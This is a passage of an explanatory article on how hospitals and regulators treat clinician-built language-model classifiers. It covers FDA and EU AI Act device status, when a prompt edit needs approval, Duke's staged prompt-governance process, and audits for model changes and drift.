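### Two tools that a clinician might build

A physician might build one classifier that extracts helmet use for a study and another that reads emergency notes and flags patients for psychiatric assessment. The law treats the two very differently, even if they use the same language model and prompts of the same length.

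The helmet classifier is probably not a medical device in either jurisdiction, because nobody uses its labels to diagnose or treat a patient. The AI Act also excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research. The physician still needs any ethics approval and data protection the study requires. The classifier's status could change if the physician began to call in patients labelled "no helmet" to check for head injuries, because the same prompt would then be guiding treatment.

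The self-harm flag resembles one of the FDA's examples of a device, software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician. A tool for less urgent conditions might be exempt, like the FDA's example of software that reads a radiologist's report for signs of low bone density and lists follow-up options. To be exempt, the physician's tool would also have to explain the basis for its output, and highlighting a phrase in the note would not be enough. The physician would need to describe how the tool works and report its validation results, which is another reason to test it on a random sample.

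In the EU, the self-harm flag could be high-risk either as an emergency triage system, in which case the duties would apply from December 2027, or as medical device software, in which case they would apply from August 2028.

The company that makes a language model is not normally responsible for medical uses it did not intend. Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use. If a physician builds a classifier at work, the provider would usually be the hospital. A hospital that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one also takes on the provider's duties. In the US, the FDA's 2022 policy on software functions did not treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers if they made an app solely for their own practice and did not promote it to others. A physician who shares a prompt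 with other hospitals may lose that protection. Covington reported that the FDA planned to revise this policy in its 2026 fiscal year.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has a separate exemption for devices that a hospital makes and uses in-house. The hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity, and it must have a quality management system, document the design and review experience from clinical use. It must also explain why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs equally well. A hospital could struggle to meet that last condition if a company already sells a self-harm alert. It is less clear whether the exemption also keeps a tool out of the AI Act's high-risk category. For medical devices, that depends on whether an outside body must assess the product, and in-house devices generally avoid this assessment.

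### When a prompt edit needs approval

Under the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Telling the model that "ns" means "not stated" is very unlikely to qualify, while extending a self-harm flag from adults to children probably would. An edit that makes the model count overdoses of unclear intent as self-harm is harder to classify, because the tool's purpose stays the same but it flags different patients.

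A hospital can reduce this uncertainty if its original assessment lists the edits it expects and the test each must pass. The FDA accepts similar plans, called predetermined change control plans, for AI devices. For a helmet study, no regulator has to approve an edit, but the physician still has to test the new prompt and report which version produced the data.

The EU's treatment of older systems creates an incentive to leave them unchanged. A hospital with a self-harm flag in use before December 2027 could put off the new duties by never modifying it substantially, even if experience showed that the flag's definition was wrong.

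### How Duke approves prompts

Duke University's health system has published one of the most detailed accounts of how a hospital governs prompts that clinicians write. Its platform, Scout, answers questions about one patient's record at a time, with links to the source. Clinicians can save a prompt for reuse, and *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* sets out what Duke requires before more people may use it:

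| Stage | Users | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval, but the user checks every output |
| Trial | About 1–5 | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least 5 patient cases |
| Limited launch | About 6–20 | At least 30 runs evaluated, including for safety, with results sent to a central team |
| Duke Approved | All eligible | Continuing automated checks, with major findings reported to governance |

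Requiring more evidence for prompts with more users is sensible, because an error in a shared prompt affects more patients. However, the thresholds are low, and Duke has not validated them independently. With five cases, "over 85 per cent" means that all five must succeed, and a prompt that fails in 20 per cent of cases would still pass about one time in three. Even 30 runs without a failure are compatible with an error rate as high as 9.5 per cent.

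Clinicians had used 752 saved prompts 15,322 times by August 2026, and only two of these prompts had reached the final stage. Most of the others therefore depended on clinicians or small teams to catch errors. A clinician can check every output when asking about one patient, but not when a classifier labels 10,000 notes.

The process caught a serious error in April 2026, when clinicians testing a prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the problem. The team told the model to copy doses word for word and never to calculate them. It later added this rule to Scout's general instructions so that it applied to all users.

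Duke lets any user write prompts, because earlier restrictions had led people to keep their prompts in personal documents, where nobody could monitor them. It gives each saved prompt an identifier and logs every run with the response, its sources and any feedback. When someone finds a defect, the team can identify the users it may have affected.

Other institutions apply more of their controls at the start. At University Hospital Bonn, 22 radiologists tested a language model for a week in July 2025 using prewritten prompt templates. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) reports that the project involved hospital management, the data protection and information security officers, the compliance department and the works council, which represents employees. Involving all five may be reasonable when introducing a model, but a physician who needed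 their approval for a sentence about "ns" would probably leave the prompt unchanged.

### Keeping a classifier safe after approval

A hospital can adapt these practices to a classifier that labels thousands of notes. The hospital should record the exact prompt, the model version and settings, the date, the test result and the person who approved each change. If a physician discovers in June that an edit in March made the classifier mislabel notes containing "helmet, no LOC", staff can use the record to find which notes need new labels.

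Someone other than the author should approve changes to the prompt, based on test results as well as the wording. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a stricter process for Hyperscribe, a commercial AI agent, in which every change must pass controlled experiments against benchmarks before release.

A new model version can change more labels than any edit to the prompt. Before switching, the hospital can run the new version on notes that the old one has already labelled and compare the labels. If 150 of 10,000 labels differ, a physician can read those notes in two and a half hours. Running the old version twice on the same notes beforehand shows how many labels change by chance. The comparison cannot reveal errors that both versions make, so it does not replace a test on a fresh sample.

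Accuracy can also decline while the model stays the same, for instance when a department adopts a new template for its notes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models that evaluate other models' output, recommends audit logs, version tracking, monitoring for drift and periodic revalidation. For a classifier, revalidation means regular blind audits of randomly selected notes.

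A small audit can miss a large change in the error rate. Suppose the rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, and the hospital investigates whenever an audit finds more errors than chance would explain. With a false alarm rate of about 3 per cent, an audit of 100 notes would detect the change only 55 per cent of the time. An audit of 300 notes would detect it about 92 per cent of the time and require ten hours' work from two labellers. Quarterly audits of this size would take about 40 hours a year, which is worthwhile for a self-harm alert but unnecessary for a helmet study that labels its notes once.

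These safeguards will not be carried out reliably unless they are somebody's job. For each classifier, the hospital should name an owner who has paid time for the audits and the authority to switch the classifier off. The physician who built it is the obvious candidate, but a colleague should run the audits. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over, the hospital should stop using the classifier.
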